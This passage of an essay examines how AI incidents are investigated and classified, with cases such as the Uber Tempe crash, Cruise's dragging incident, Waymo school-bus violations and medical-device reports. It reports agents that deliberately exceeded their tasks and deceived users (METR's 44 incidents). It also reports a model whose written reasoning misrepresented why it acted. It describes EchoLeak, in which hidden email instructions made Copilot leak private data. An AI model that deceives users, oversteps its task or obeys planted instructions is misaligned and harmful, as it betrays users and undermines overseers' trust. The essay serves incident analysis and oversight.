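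The board said the probable cause was that the supervisor failed to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

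The board could give this account without knowing why the software took the woman for a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next. It expected a system under development to make such mistakes and asked what Uber had done to keep them from killing anyone. Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians in the road. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its supervisors said they routinely met people crossing outside pedestrian crossings, and it used motorised dummies to train supervisors for such encounters.

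Someone who thinks every AI incident is partly a mechanism gap can reply that correct labels would probably have saved the woman. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road if it labelled the person consistently and measured their speed. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things by then, including the rule about discarding earlier positions, so the simulation does not show how much the better labels mattered. Uber could also find out that the labels were unreliable without knowing why.

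The investigation went well partly because Uber had built its software in separate stages for labelling, path prediction and braking, and each stage left a record that a person could read. An end-to-end system might leave investigators no record of a label or a predicted path. The Tempe report therefore weakens the 2016 warning more for software built in stages than for the kind Iagnemma described. Agents built on language models leave written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was a poor guide to why the model acted.

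### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped with her underneath, then drove about 20 feet further, dragging her. She was severely injured. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

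Exponent identified no failure of hardware or software. Before the other car hit the pedestrian, she walked across the taxi's lane. A machine-learned predictor predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the taxi gained about 8 mph while she was still in its lane. The software then predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. After the collision, it lost track of her. She landed about 21 feet in front of the taxi, which could have avoided her by braking immediately but began to brake only just before it hit her.

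The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over when it should have stayed put. A map error contributed, because the software did not detect that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout. The taxi came to a stop again only because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

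Cruise's staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that developers' opinions of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. No developer could have tested for every detail of this freak event, but they could have applied a broader rule that a car that has just hit something it can't identify should not move until someone has checked what is underneath. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, and Cruise could have made it wait for them without understanding how its software tracks people. Waiting can leave taxis blocking traffic, which people had criticised Cruise for, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

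Both reports came from firms Cruise was paying, and Exponent's is heavily redacted in places. Koopman advises readers to assume the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

Cruise's conduct afterwards shows why outsiders need the power to demand records. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. According to Cruise, its staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but did not mention the dragging. Internet problems in three of the meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

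Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

The October reports omitted the part of this accident for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible, so a researcher who relied on them would have recorded a collision caused by a hit-and-run driver. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA, it found four more that needed additional details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

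### Waymo cars and school buses

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. A defect could cause the cars to slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo had filed a recall over the defect in December 2025 and told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*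 (2026). Waymo says it has not received a citation over a school bus since March.

If the same fault caused the later incidents, Waymo either misunderstood it or did not repair it properly. NHTSA is still examining the cause and whether the repair was adequate. The cars often slowed or stopped before passing, so the software probably detected the bus, or at least some reason to stop, and then wrongly decided that the car could proceed. That decision could have come from a learned network, a written rule or both, and the public record does not show which.

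The timing of the incidents alone does not prove that the repair failed. Suppose the cars illegally passed 10 buses in 4 million miles before the update and 15 in 30 million miles after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the rate fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per million miles. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is hidden, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

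### Counting incidents by cause

A few detailed inquiries cannot show how common each kind of cause is. Researchers have therefore also tried to classify incidents in bulk.

In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues classified 266 safety events involving medical devices that use machine learning, all reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and October 2021. They attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people used it, but the problems with use were about four times as likely to cause harm. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of events.

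These figures are weaker evidence for ordinary causes than they look, because the researchers sorted the events with an existing scheme for problems with health information technology. If a device misreads a blurred scan, such a scheme can count the event as an input problem, since a sharper scan would have prevented it. The 82% figure doesn't show whether anyone knew beforehand how the network would respond to blurred scans, so it can't rule out gaps in understanding of how the network works. The sample also predates today's chatbots and agents.

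The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, has a method for classifying incidents by technical cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database attributed this to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data were skewed. The label identifies a likely type of cause, but the public information was not enough to establish what happened in Luda's training, such as whether the instructions to human raters had encouraged the remarks.

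Broad categories can also combine different faults. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same automated vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one, and in the other the software misidentified a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions that caused similar injuries and happened because conditions differed from those in training. An engineer trying to prevent the next accident would need to know how the two accidents differed.

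The most relevant collection for agents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR began the list for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of risks inside AI companies in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR used a language model to score how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive people. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

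METR did not classify the incidents by cause, and the way it collected them rules out using them to estimate rates.

| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 | The most interesting of many attempts to cheat, after a quick review |
| Public documents | 24 | Every incident that a language model found with enough detail |
| AI companies, anonymously | 2 | The companies shared them |

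Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how often its models misbehave. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The collection shows that agents do these things, but it cannot show how often, or whether the usual cause is a flawed reward, a careless instruction or something nobody understands.

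### Why the shares cannot settle the question

Even a much larger sample would leave a wide range of possible answers if its reports lacked evidence about the models. Let *g* be the share of incidents that the evidence identifies as mechanism gaps, and *u* the share with too little evidence to decide. The true share then lies somewhere in the range

*g* ≤ true share ≤ *g* + *u*.

Suppose that out of 100 reports, five clearly describe a gap, 35 clearly do not, and 60 contain too little information to tell. The true share could be anything from 5% to 65%. If researchers leave out the 60 unclear reports, they get 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. That figure is reliable only if the unclear cases resemble the clear ones. They probably don't, because incidents that nobody understands are the hardest to report clearly.

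Many classification schemes hide this problem because their fixed lists of causes don't include "unknown". The coder must choose the closest match, usually a familiar one. Mechanism gaps are especially likely to go unrecorded this way. If a model had become malicious after training on insecure code before February 2025, the coder could not have chosen "emergent misalignment", because nobody had described it. The coder would probably have chosen "bad training data", which is true but leaves out what was surprising.

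A form that does offer "unknown" can lead to the opposite mistake. A company may choose it to avoid admitting that staff ignored a warning, just as its own post-mortem may understate what the company knew. An investigator may also choose it because they lack access, even though the developer could have explained the incident quickly.

The Tempe crash is hard to classify under any scheme that allows only one cause per incident. A coder who followed the board's statement of probable cause would record human error. One who looked for the technical fault would record a misclassified pedestrian, and another might record poor safety management, since the board traced several contributing factors to it. All three choices are defensible. If the scheme allows several causes, the shares add up to more than 100%, so a large share for process failures no longer implies a small share for mechanism gaps.

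Process failures are also easier to find. Investigators can read a company's policies, count how often it reviewed its recordings and establish who was watching the road. To identify a mechanism gap, they usually have to search the research literature and the developer's records for earlier warnings. When investigators have little time or access, they will tend to find a process failure and stop.

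### What agent investigators would need

Ezell and colleagues set out what information an investigator would need to investigate agent incidents better. They sort possible causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though they stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

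To test for these causes, investigators would need three kinds of information:

- activity logs, including the agent's instructions, everything it read, its written reasoning and its actions
- documentation of the system and how it had changed, with access to the exact version involved so that investigators could run it again
- details of the agent's tools, including what they allowed it to do and any errors they produced

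Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. A message containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the problem, but its public notices do not explain why the assistant complied. It might have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, in which case marking outside text more clearly might help. Or it might have recognised the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway, which would suggest changing how the model responds to instructions it identifies as hostile. Without logs of the model's inputs and reasoning, outsiders cannot tell which remedy is right or whether Microsoft's fix addresses the cause.

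This information can also disappear. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored users' conversations with its models for 30 days and kept those that violated its rules for longer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. Such limits protect privacy, but investigators who start months after an incident may find no logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete records for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation seems likely, and keep records longer for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks.

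Even complete logs would not show where an agent's tendency came from. At Tempe, investigators could find the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions because engineers had written it. An agent's tendency may come from millions of training episodes, so METR wants root-cause inquiries to include searches of the training data and, ideally, retraining.

Reporting laws differ in how much companies must say about causes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of the accompanying code of practice, from 2025, companies would provide the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use. Two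 companies could therefore both comply, one by citing a missing filter and the other by describing the rewards used to train the model.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, provides for less detailed reports, which give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Officials could use these reports to count incidents and notice clusters, but they would have to ask the developers for more information to sort the incidents by cause.
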